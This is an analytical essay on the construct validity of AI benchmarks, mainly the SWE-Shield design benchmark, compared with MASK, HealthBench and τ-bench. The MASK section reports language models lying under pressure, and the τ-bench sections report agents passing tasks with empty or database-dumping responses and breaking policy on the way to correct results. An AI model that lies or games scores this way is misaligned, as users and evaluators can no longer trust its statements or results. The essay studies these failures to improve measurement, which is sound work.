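| Scoring | From an agent's patches to its DSR | The labels are right, and one violation should decide an issue | The judges matched experts in 80.8% of cases |
| Generalisation | From this DSR to the agent's expected DSR on other issues of the same kind | The issues and constraints are a large and representative sample | About 250 issues per agent, from two or four projects |
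| Extrapolation | From compliance with recorded rules to good design in practice | Agents that follow recorded rules also respect unrecorded ones | No comparison with maintainers' decisions |
| Use | From good design to a decision, such as which agent to buy | The decision turns out better than it would without the score | None |

Strong evidence for one inference can't make up for missing evidence for another. If the judges became 99% accurate, the scoring step would be nearly secure, but there would be no more evidence about unrecorded rules. Improving one step can also weaken another. For example, replacing the judges with static checkers would strengthen scoring but make extrapolation harder, because the benchmark would cover fewer rules.

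As a routine precaution, Yu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. This makes the results easier to repeat, but it doesn't show how much an agent's DSR would vary at the settings people normally use. The generalisation step has to account for that variation.

Kane's approach is useful because the evidence it requires depends on how ambitious the claim is. A company that only wants fewer violations of recorded rules can stop after generalisation, without a theory of good design or an opinion on whether language models have design ability.

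One objection to the final step comes from Cizek, who argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that "validity" has come to cover both what a score means and whether people should use it for some purpose, and that these two concerns are incompatible. Suppose that DSR measured design perfectly until developers began training agents to maximise it, and the agents learned to avoid any code that a constraint might cover. Using the score as a training target would have been a mistake, but the original scores would still have meant what they seemed to mean. Kane's chain can treat meaning and use as separate steps, but Cizek would also examine them with different methods.

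A more serious objection for a benchmark like SWE-Shield, from Freiesleben, is that Kane's approach explains how to test an interpretation but gives little help with defining the construct. The extrapolation step in the table ends at "good design in practice", which no step in the chain defines. Freiesleben notes that Kane himself thinks claims about theoretical constructs typically require a network of the kind Cronbach and Meehl proposed.

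### A network of expected relations

Freiesleben argues that Cronbach and Meehl's network is the best available approach for language models, and turns it into a procedure. Researchers first specify the network, then build a benchmark for each narrow task that belongs to the capability. They combine the results and compare the correlations with those the network predicts. If the correlations don't match, the researchers revise the benchmarks or the network.

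Freiesleben uses reasoning as his example and takes the network from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported account of human cognitive abilities. The network predicts that reasoning scores should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. If a model did extremely well on the reasoning tasks and very badly on working memory, as some studies have reported, either the tests or the theory would need re-examining.

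Software design has no theory of comparable standing. The developers of a design benchmark would have to propose relations of their own, such as:

- Among patches that pass the tests, maintainers accept more of those that satisfy their constraints.
- Programmers find it easier to build on those patches later.
- An agent's DSR correlates more strongly with its score on an independent design benchmark than with its score on mathematics problems.
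- If maintainers consider two patches equally good, the one that looks more like the merged patch is no more likely to count as satisfied.

The last prediction would help to detect a score that rewards imitation. Writing the predictions down in advance matters because they can then fail.

The independent benchmark in the third prediction would also have to be well validated. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure creates "a false sense of security". They discuss COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It defines reoffending as a new arrest, so its scores would probably agree with other tools that count arrests. They would all miss crimes that led to no arrest and include arrests of innocent people. Similarly, two benchmarks that both use language models to extract rules from review comments could agree because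 they share the same extraction errors.

A failed prediction doesn't show whether the benchmark or the network is wrong. If maintainers turned out not to prefer compliant patches, the labels might be inaccurate, or the network might be wrong about how much maintainers care about design. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. Freiesleben recommends suspecting the benchmark first, because benchmark design is much less mature than psychological testing. This makes sense when the network comes from decades of research on human reasoning, but it is less convincing for software design, where the network would be as new as the benchmark.

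Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, writes that few psychologists test their measures against a network as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Freiesleben thinks AI researchers have an advantage, because giving a model another hundred tests is much easier than giving them to a person. But this only helps with tests that run automatically. A network for design would also need the opinions of maintainers, who are as busy as any other human participants.

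### How model size can pose as a capability

Researchers often use a latent factor model to compare a network with data. Its basic equation is

```
x = L f + e
```

For one language model, x is the list of its scores on p benchmarks, and f is the list of its values on k unobserved capabilities, called factors, with k smaller than p. L is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each score depends on each factor. The remainder, e, contains measurement errors and anything specific to a single benchmark. Researchers observe only x and estimate the loadings from the correlations between benchmark scores across many models.

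Suppose two design benchmarks depend on the same factor, with standardised loadings of 0.8 and 0.7. If they have nothing else in common, their scores should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. High loadings on a shared design factor would be convergent evidence, and a mathematics benchmark's low loading on that factor would be discriminant evidence.

Larger models do better at almost everything. Suppose that scores on a design benchmark and a geography quiz each correlate at 0.7 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count, and are otherwise unrelated. The two sets of scores will still correlate at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. A factor analysis that omits size will find a common factor, which a researcher might call "general ability". Human testing doesn't have quite the same problem, because people have no known design parameter that predicts their performance on most tests.

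Ryan Kearns examined this problem in his 2025 master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. He used the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which range from detecting sarcasm to keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64. After he removed the part of each score that parameter count predicted, the average correlation was still 0.48. A standard factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the subtasks' shared variance.

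Kearns regards that factor as a proxy for model size, but the evidence supports a weaker conclusion because size explained only 47% of the factor's variation. The rest might reflect training data quality, for example, or a real general ability.

His alternative, the structured capabilities model, lets size influence the capabilities without being one of them:

```
f  = w × log(n) + u
x' = L f + e
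```

Here n is the number of parameters, w is the effect of size on each capability, and u is the part of each capability that size doesn't explain. The scores x' are transformed to allow for guessing and for the way improvement slows as a model approaches a perfect score. Kearns compared this model with one that used the same transformed scores but left out size:

| Measure of fit | Without size | With size | Better value |
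|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | 0.984 | 0.978 | Higher |
| RMSEA | 0.062 | 0.068 | Lower |
| AIC | 222,038 | 218,743 | Lower |
| BIC | 222,703 | 219,439 | Lower |

CFI and RMSEA measure how well a model reproduces the observed correlations. By the usual conventions, a CFI of at least 0.95 is excellent and an RMSEA of up to 0.10 is acceptable, so both models fit well, and the one without size fits slightly better. AIC and BIC score a model on how probable it makes the data, with a penalty for each additional parameter. The structured model does much better on both, which Kearns takes as evidence that it explains the benchmark scores better. But the structured model is also given each language model's size, so much of its advantage may only show that size helps to predict scores, which was already well known.

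The dominant factor disappeared both in the structured model, whose three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, and in the model that used transformed scores without size, where the split was 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made little further difference. Size still explained between 38% and 55% of the variation in each of the structured model's three factors.

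Kearns then tested whether his capability estimates could predict new results. He left out one subtask at a time, estimated the capabilities from the other 18, and used the lower 80% of scores on the missing subtask to predict the top 20%. The structured model's average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an earlier method that doesn't account for measurement error and 3.561 for predictions from size alone. It beat the earlier method on 12 of the 19 subtasks.

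The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), a value that matches a test treating the two sets of errors as unrelated samples. Pairing the errors by subtask makes better use of the data and gives a p-value of about 0.18. One subtask, about the order of events in a person's day, accounts for 70% of the average improvement. Without it, the errors are 0.89 and 0.99. The structured model is a sensible way to separate size from capability, but these results don't yet show that it makes better predictions.

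Kearns also disagrees with Freiesleben about where a network should come from. He expects theories of human cognition to mislead researchers who apply them to language models. He cites Ilić and Gignac, who tried to sort benchmark tasks by the abilities in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory and couldn't get an acceptable fit. Freiesleben accepts that the network for language models may end up different, but he would still start with the human theory because people who read that a model can "reason" will understand the word in its human sense.

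SWE-Shield's published results cover only seven agents, too few for a factor model of design ability. An early study used 29 language models and still got a poor fit. Researchers could instead compare Yu and colleagues' 1,842 patches, measuring each one in several ways, such as by its constraint labels, maintainers' opinions, and how easily someone can extend it. But the difficulty of an issue could then confound the analysis, just as model size could. Patches for easy issues would tend to look good on every measure, so researchers might mistake easy issues for good design.

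### Borsboom's demand for a cause

Even a network that fits the data perfectly may leave the source of the scores uncertain. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, express the problem in one equation:

```
p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)
```

Here o is everything researchers observe, z is the hidden attribute, and q is a theory of how the two are related. The data determine p(o), but without further assumptions they don't constrain q. Incompatible theories can therefore fit the same observations equally well, and more observations of the same kind won't help choose between them. Suppose agents with a high DSR also write patches that maintainers like. The cause could be skill at design, or familiarity with the project's old code. Testing the agents on private projects they can't have seen would provide a new kind of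 evidence.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom builds this concern into the definition of validity. On his account, as Freiesleben describes it, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets both conditions, because temperature is real and makes the liquid expand. Borsboom holds that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." For example, shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren because both increase with age, but it is not a test of reading, since differences in reading ability don't cause differences in shoe size.

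Freiesleben thinks this asks too much of research on language models. It isn't clear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. Researchers who study models' inner workings have found mechanisms for narrow abilities, such as addition or recalling facts about Paris, but have made only fragmentary progress on broad capabilities. If researchers had to wait for such discoveries, nobody could use benchmarks to talk about capabilities. He adds that a causal structure, if there is one, should produce systematic correlations, so a network that fits the data is at least a necessary step.

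Borsboom's conditions are easier to meet for design than for reasoning, because design can be a property of the patch instead of the agent. Whether a patch calls an existing function or copies its code is a fact about the code. Researchers could test the causal condition by editing patches to make pairs that differ in one design feature, such as calling the function or copying it, and checking that the label changes. They would also check that it doesn't change when two patches differ only in variable names, comments or length. This experiment would need little help from maintainers. It could show that compliance causes the labels, but not whether compliance makes a patch better or whether an agent has a stable ability to design well.

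### Where the accounts disagree

Suppose DSR predicts maintainers' decisions very well, but only because some agents saw more of a project's history in training and imitate its habits. On Kane's account, a company that maintains the project could justify using DSR to predict whose patches it will accept. Salaudeen and colleagues take a similar view, following the psychometricians Lissitz and Samuelsen, who argue that a reliable predictor can be valid for a practical use even if nobody agrees on what it measures.

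The same scores may not support a researcher's claim that one agent is better at design, even if they support the company's conclusion. Cronbach and Meehl would count it as evidence against the researcher's claim if DSR correlated more strongly with measures of familiarity than with other measures of design. Borsboom would reject the claim outright, because familiarity produces the differences in the scores.

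The accounts can also disagree in the opposite direction. If the labels responded correctly to every edited pair of patches, but all the agents on the market were equally good at design, the labels would meet Borsboom's conditions for the patches. But differences in DSR between agents would be noise, so they wouldn't correlate with anything in a network or give a buyer a reason to prefer one agent. This is plausible, since three of the four agents on Pro have nearly the same DSR.

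Evidence can't settle some disagreements about design. One maintainer may accept duplicated code to avoid a dependency on another part of the program, while another would prefer the dependency. Jacobs and Wallach call a construct essentially contested if people hold several, sometimes conflicting, understandings of it. They argue that debates about mathematical definitions of fairness are often really debates about values, and that developers should state which understanding they are measuring. SWE-Shield combines the preferences of six projects in its scores, so where those preferences reflect different values, an agent's average DSR doesn't correspond to any single view of good design.

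## How do benchmarks of honesty, medical advice and policy compliance handle the same gap?

Benchmarks in other fields also score a proxy for a quality nobody can observe. MASK scores honesty by comparing a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. HealthBench scores medical advice against criteria written by physicians. τ-bench scores policy compliance by checking the state of a company's database after an AI agent has dealt with a customer.

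### Is it honesty or just knowledge?

Model developers have often treated TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, as a test of honesty, but a model that has learned a misconception as fact can fail it without being dishonest. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how far safety benchmarks of this kind differ from ordinary capability benchmarks.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as GSM8K, and put all the scores on a common scale. Principal component analysis then gave them the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variance, and they used it as each model's capabilities score. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with higher values meaning safer behaviour:

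| Benchmark | Intended quality | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, questions with enough information | Avoiding social bias | 76.8% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social bias | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

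For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5%. The ranking of models by TruthfulQA score therefore matched their ranking by general capability about as closely as the two mathematics sections' rankings of students match each other.

Two measures of the same construct can also give very different results. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy across language models, while another, root mean square calibration error, had one of only 20.1%. Take two models that answer yes-or-no questions. One always reports 50% confidence and is right half of the time, and the other always reports 95% and is right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores, where lower is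 better, differ by a factor of five:

```
0.50 × (1 − 0.50)² + 0.50 × (0 − 0.50)² = 0.25
0.95 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.05 × (0 − 0.95)² = 0.0475
```

A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability may still measure the right thing, because more capable models might really be more truthful. But a better score on it is weak evidence of progress on safety in particular. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as *Safetywashing* acknowledges. The paper also describes the sycophancy correlation as low because it is negative, but −66.8% is still a strong correlation with capability. Desai and colleagues' 2026 comparison of 56 benchmarks is a larger discriminant test, though it doesn't correct for general ability.

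### How MASK separates the two

A team with several of the same members built the distinction into *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). They define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends someone to accept as true. They treat a model's consistent answers to neutral questions as its belief, so they don't have to settle whether models believe things as people do.

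Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false. It might, for instance, ask for a press release that praises the government for nearly eliminating poverty. The researchers also put the question to the model neutrally three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, add two related questions to check consistency. An LLM judge extracts the answer from each response, and a program compares the answers:

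| Answer to neutral questions | Statement under pressure | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Honest | Accurate |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Lie | Accurate |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Honest | Inaccurate |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | Lie | Inaccurate |
| Above 5% | Evasive | Not a lie | Accurate |
| Inconsistent | Any | Not a lie | No belief |

The benchmark succeeded in separating honesty from accuracy. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty, a pattern that a benchmark measuring only knowledge would not have produced.

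However, the honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so it rewards evasion, and a program that replied "no comment" to everything would score 100%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of examples, the lowest rate among ten leading models of early 2025, which gives it a score of 73.4%. No model in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of examples, so at least 27 points of Claude's score must come from evasive answers and examples where it had no consistent belief.

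This also complicates the result for compute. Larger models answered the neutral questions more consistently, so they had more opportunities to lie by MASK's definition. This difference could account for part of the negative correlation. Leaving out examples without a consistent belief, as Ren and colleagues do in another analysis, would remove this source of error.

The paper offers several kinds of evidence that the score measures lying. The automated labels agreed with manual ones in 86.4% of 150 examples. When GPT-4o was asked outside its assigned role whether its earlier statement was true, its replies matched the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time. This second check is less independent than it looks, because asking a model about its statement without pressure is much like asking the original neutral questions. A better check used the models' choices between unrelated outcomes, such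 as returning a lost wallet or falsifying a financial report. Models that placed more value on the honest outcomes lied less often, with a correlation of −51.9% with all examples included.

The benchmark still leaves out part of honesty. It counts only explicit falsehoods, so a model can mislead people by omitting facts without lowering its score. It also doesn't check intent, which Ren and colleagues assume from the situation in the prompt. One of its six kinds of scenario has no neutral questions. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the prompt supplies the relevant facts in these scenarios. A model that misread them could be recorded as lying.

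### Criteria written by physicians

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to measure the quality of models' responses in conversations about health. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar benchmark for Chinese medicine, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, most of which were generated by models. GPT-4.1 checks whether each response meets the criteria for its conversation.

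HealthBench's criteria carry between −10 and +10 points, so good features can compensate for bad ones. A response about chest pain might earn points for explaining the possible causes clearly, even if it loses some for not telling the patient to call an ambulance. In SWE-Shield, by contrast, a single violation outweighs any number of satisfied constraints. HealthBench can represent how serious a failure is, but only if the physicians chose the right weights. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that the physicians gave no transparent rationale for their weights.

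Physicians wrote the criteria, which is evidence of content validity, but two physicians may still apply the same criterion differently. OpenAI therefore had physicians grade some of the responses too. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. When physicians checked the same response against the same criterion, they disagreed 22.5% of the time.

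Agreement of 77.5% sounds high, but the physicians marked criteria as met 77.0% of the time, so they would often have agreed by chance. If every case had two graders, as 94% did, and the pass rate were the same throughout, kappa would be about 0.36:

```
chance agreement = 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.646
kappa            = (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) = 0.36
```

OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, with both rates between 55% and 75%. This is a fair defence of using GPT-4.1 as the grader, but it also means that matching a physician is a rather low standard on these criteria.

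Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for the source of the disagreement. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. They interpret the remainder as noise in the physicians' judgements, but it must also include real differences between responses, because their model has no separate term for whether a particular response meets a criterion. A kappa of 0.36 suggests that roughly a fifth of the total variation is agreement about particular responses, which leaves about 60% as disagreement.

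Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was medical, almost the same rate as in cases with no uncertainty (13.2%). Missing context and ambiguous wording therefore seem to matter more than hard medical questions, although these categories explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

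### A successor, and a test against patient records

HealthBench Professional, which followed in 2026, uses conversations between clinicians and models. According to *MDIA* (2026), OpenAI selected 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations and also scored responses written by physicians, which received 0.437. This score lets readers compare a model with a person, but it may be low because the physicians' responses were incomplete or because the criteria require things that a good physician would reasonably leave out.

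The successor also adjusts scores for response length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) notes, because length can influence automated grading. Without this adjustment, a model could gain points by mentioning everything a criterion might cover.

*Position* (2026) compared the criteria with clinical guidelines and found support for 881 of the 985 clinical criteria (89%), while 28 contradicted the guidelines. *Position* claims 86% support after allowing for errors by the language model that did the matching. These findings partly answer the objection that such criteria have no stated basis in evidence, but they don't justify the criteria's weights.

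A medically correct criterion can still measure responses poorly. In *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a judge flagged 29.6% of the criteria for combining several requirements. Suppose one criterion requires a response to recommend rest and fluids. A response that mentions only rest gets no credit, but would get half if each requirement were a separate criterion. If the criterion required rest or fluids, splitting it would lower that response's score instead. Splitting such criteria changed scores on the affected conversations by up to 15.9 percentage points, but it didn't change the ranking of the six models tested. The flaw therefore matters more for judging how good a model is than for comparing models.

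None of these checks shows whether models with high scores give better care. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) found that 45% of 56 medical benchmarks did not address the relationship between their scores and clinical performance. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, tested this relationship for MedQA, an older benchmark of medical exam questions. They took the drug or diagnosis in each correct answer and found ten patient records in which a physician had chosen the same one. They then compared models' accuracy on the questions and the records:

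| Model | MedQA | Patient records | Records, if the exam answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The rank correlation between the first two columns of scores is about −0.04, although Alaa and colleagues call the relationship modest. GPT-4's result is hard to interpret because it often gave no answer for the real records, but excluding it raises the correlation to only 0.12. With seven models, the true correlation could be strongly positive or strongly negative.

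The last column is a little more favourable to MedQA, because models did 1 to 14 points better on records that matched questions they had answered correctly. MedQA may therefore help predict which cases a model will get right, even though it doesn't show which model is best.

The matching was also crude. Two patients who receive the same drug can have very different problems, and the exam lists possible answers, which real practice doesn't. Alaa and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept, and it doesn't test HealthBench, whose open-ended conversations might predict clinical performance better or worse than the exam does.

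### When the right final state is enough

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, created a benchmark in which an agent serves customers of a shop or an airline. The agent receives the company's policy and tools for reading and changing its database, while another language model plays the customer. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but will accept whichever saves more money if only one is possible. The agent succeeds if the final database contains the return and no other change, and its messages include the two amounts the customer could save:

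```
reward = (database matches the expected state) × (messages contain the required information)
```

Each factor is either 0 or 1. Whether this scoring is justified depends on how carefully the tasks were written. Yao and colleagues revised each customer's instructions until the policy and the customer's wishes allowed only one outcome, so they could check compliance by comparing two databases instead of relying on subjective judgement. They concede that a correct result may be "necessary but not sufficient", since an agent could process a return without first getting the confirmation that the policy requires. Yu and colleagues make a similar argument about design constraints, but the case that a correct result is necessary is stronger for τ-bench because its tasks were written to have a single correct outcome.

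Yao and colleagues also removed the policy to test whether agents used it. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the retail tasks, so most of its retail success evidently came from common sense. Of the 36 retail failures they analysed, 55% involved wrong details or information, and only about 25% came from misunderstanding the shop's rules or procedures. The airline score is therefore much better evidence of policy compliance than the retail score.

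But the airline tasks had a different flaw. In some of them, the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the agent should leave the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed all of these tasks, which made up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. The empty agent therefore beat GPT-4o, which had passed about 35% of the airline tasks. An agent that printed the whole database could pass a few more, because the benchmark checks only whether the required text appears somewhere in the agent's messages.

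Tasks that call for refusing a forbidden request belong in the benchmark, because refusing is part of following a policy. But the final database is the same whether the agent understood the rule or did nothing. Requiring the agent to explain its refusal would help, as would reporting results on these tasks separately from the rest.

### Rules broken on the way to a correct result

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked at how agents reached the correct state. GPT-5 judged each conversation on six points, including whether the agent followed the policy, described it correctly and reported data accurately. A success counted only if the agent met all six:

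| Agent | Retail, original | Retail, all six met | Airline, original | Airline, all six met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the original successes failed this stricter test, and Kimi overtook Mistral on the retail tasks. Because the ranking changed, this problem is more serious than the combined criteria in HealthBench Professional.

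GPT-5 was both a judge and one of the agents, and may have judged its own conversations too leniently. Cao and colleagues manually reviewed all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had rejected and confirmed about 94% to 95% of the rejections for each agent. This shows that few of the rejections were wrong, but not how many violations GPT-5 missed in its own conversations or the other agents'. They also note that the test doesn't cover unwritten expert norms and treats every violation as equally serious.

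The severity of a policy violation matters a good deal. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) studied τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and found a procedural violation in 48 of the 58 conversations where Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score. But across all of Claude's conversations, 449 of the 723 violations consisted of sending the customer a message and using a tool in the same step. The customer might never notice this, whereas changing a booking without permission would be much worse.

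According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), τ²-bench checks written statements about the outcome as well as the database. In another successor, *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), an AI developer instead has to build the customer-service agent from a company's records and a client's requirements. The developer can learn some undocumented intent by asking the client about anything the records leave out, so the score partly reflects whether it asks. The models tested communicated almost nothing to the client.

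### What a design benchmark could borrow

MASK's method of questioning a model twice could show why agents break design constraints. In a separate session, researchers could describe two solutions to an agent and ask which one the project would prefer. An agent that chose the wrong solution would lack knowledge of the project, while one that chose correctly but broke the constraint in its patch would have failed to apply what it knew. SWE-Shield currently records the same violation for both. Researchers could also adjust SWE-Shield's scores for patch length, as HealthBench Professional does for response length, and check whether the ranking of agents changes.

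To measure expert disagreement, several maintainers could label the same patches independently. At least three could label some of the patches, so that a disagreement has a majority side. They could also mark the cases where they lacked information. If maintainers disagree mainly in those cases, as the physicians did, recording the reasons for a constraint should make its labels more consistent.

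An empty patch should be Neutral on every constraint in SWE-Shield, so it would beat every real agent on DVR but score 0% on DSR. A patch that adds an unused function in perfect project style would be a harder test. If the judges marked its constraints as satisfied, it would earn DSR credit for code that does nothing. Researchers could also adapt the policy-removal experiment by showing an agent only the files it has to change. If its DSR hardly fell, the score would mostly reflect general programming habits instead of attention to the project's conventions.

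Researchers could check each constraint against field data by matching it with later pull requests that raise the same design problem, much as Alaa and colleagues matched exam questions with patient records. They could see whether reviewers objected more often when contributors broke the constraint. This would need no new work from maintainers, although the researchers would have to exclude the discussions that produced the constraint. Alaa and colleagues also propose that hospitals test public benchmarks on their own records and publish only the results. Software companies could do the same with their private code reviews.

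## How do benchmark papers report these limits?

Most researchers who publish a benchmark define what it measures, but few report how far off its scores might be. Bean and colleagues began their 2025 review with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of the unsuitable ones. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining 522 papers, kept 445, and answered a fixed set of questions about each:

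| What the benchmark's developers did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the construct | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Compared results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that a term such as "harmlessness" has several competing definitions or no clear one. The review's appendix lists 225 contested constructs and 203 widely agreed ones, a contested share of 53%. The appendix figures must include some papers that gave no definition, so developers may have been less likely to define contested constructs than widely agreed ones.

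The 53.4% figure is generous because a paper could qualify merely by suggesting that its design captures users' intentions better. Criterion evidence was much rarer. Only 23 papers, about 5%, compared their results with those from a more realistic setting. Bean and colleagues report that 31.2% of papers included such a comparison, but the appendix shows that most of these qualified because the benchmark was itself realistic.

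The reviewers also judged that the claims in 435 papers stayed within the scope of the definition, while those in 18 did not. This offers only limited reassurance, because claims can easily stay within a loose definition.

These rates are approximate. A second reviewer read 46 of the papers, and agreement averaged 0.524 on a version of kappa that assumes chance would pick every answer equally often. For a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to agreement on 76% of papers (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.524). Errors in both directions largely cancel out in a rate near 50%, but they tend to inflate a low rate such as the 16.0% for statistics. But it is probably easier to see whether a paper contains a statistical test than to decide whether a definition is contested.

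The sample ends in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, such as HealthBench and FrontierCode. Only 3.1% of the papers, about 14, relied entirely on LLM judges for scoring. The review therefore provides little evidence about how developers report the limits of benchmarks like SWE-Shield.

### Eight recommendations applied to SWE-Shield

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations, each with a short checklist. They suggest that developers publish their answers in an appendix and explain any item they skipped. Yu and colleagues didn't include such an appendix, but their paper contains enough detail to fill one in:

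| Recommendation | What Yu and colleagues did | What is missing | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the construct | Defined a design constraint and excluded simple style rules and functional bugs | A definition of good design, and separate scores for different kinds of constraint | Partly |
| Measure only the construct | Scored design separately from tests and checked the judges against experts | Controls for patch length and resemblance to the merged patch | Partly |
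| Use representative tasks | Had annotators review every link between an issue and a constraint | Sampling from a defined range of design problems | Partly |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Named the source benchmarks and criticised their tests and reference patches | A discussion of the broken tasks | Mostly |
| Prepare for contamination | Nothing | A test for leaks, and tasks kept private | No |
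| Use statistics to compare models | Tested the association between design scores and test results | Error margins for DSR and DVR | Partly |
| Analyse errors | Counted the constraints that all four models violated and described two failures | A check for violations that were really the judges' mistakes | Partly |
| Justify construct validity | Explained why tests aren't enough, compared other benchmarks and discussed limits | An estimate of how much the limits matter | Yes |

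This is a good record by the standards of the 445 papers. The most serious gap is contamination. SWE-Shield takes 236 of its issues from SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI had reported two months earlier that leading models could reproduce some of that benchmark's gold patches.

Yu and colleagues report no error margins for the main scores, although the differences between most of the agents are small enough to be due to chance. The omission is odd because they planned for precision when they had experts check the judges' verdicts. The experts checked 318 of 1,842 patches, which is exactly the sample size that the standard formula gives for a margin of five percentage points.

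Yu and colleagues also don't report how often patches that pass the tests violate "high-impact constraints", such as security checks. In their error analysis, they write only that this happens often, so readers can't tell whether serious violations make up half of the total or a handful of cases.

Bean and colleagues don't require a benchmark to meet every item on their checklist. They accept GSM8K as a test of grade-school mathematics, for example, although its developers conducted no error analysis. One weakness of the checklist is that it covers whether developers discuss the limits of their benchmark, but not whether the discussion would help anyone interpret a score. In SWE-Shield, for example, Yu and colleagues meet the last recommendation with a single paragraph.

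### SWE-Shield's paragraph on construct validity

In that five-sentence paragraph, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe design satisfaction directly, so they use explicit constraints in its place. They warn that the constraints may not capture all of the design intent, especially tacit or undocumented decisions. They therefore describe DSR and DVR as "approximations of design satisfaction rather than exhaustive measures". They end by arguing that compliance is necessary for a high-quality patch.

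This is a candid account of construct underrepresentation, but contrasting "approximations" with "exhaustive measures" suggests that the scores' only flaw is incompleteness. The scores also contain construct-irrelevant variance from judges' mistakes, abandoned rules, and constraints that follow the merged patch too closely. The paragraph mentions none of these.

It also gives no size or direction for the error, although Yu and colleagues could have worked out some of the directions. Missing rules make DVR too low, because a patch can't count as violating a rule that the benchmark doesn't contain. Judges' mistakes probably make it too high, because one false alarm is enough to turn a compliant patch into a violation. Suppose that half of an agent's patches comply with all their constraints and each of the others violates exactly one. Each patch has 3.6 applicable constraints, the benchmark's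 average, and the judges mislabel 10% of constraints in either direction, independently:

```
compliant patch keeps its result:  0.9^3.6       = 0.68
violating patch escapes notice:    0.1 × 0.9^2.6 = 0.08

measured DVR = 0.5 × (1 − 0.68) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.08) = 0.62
```

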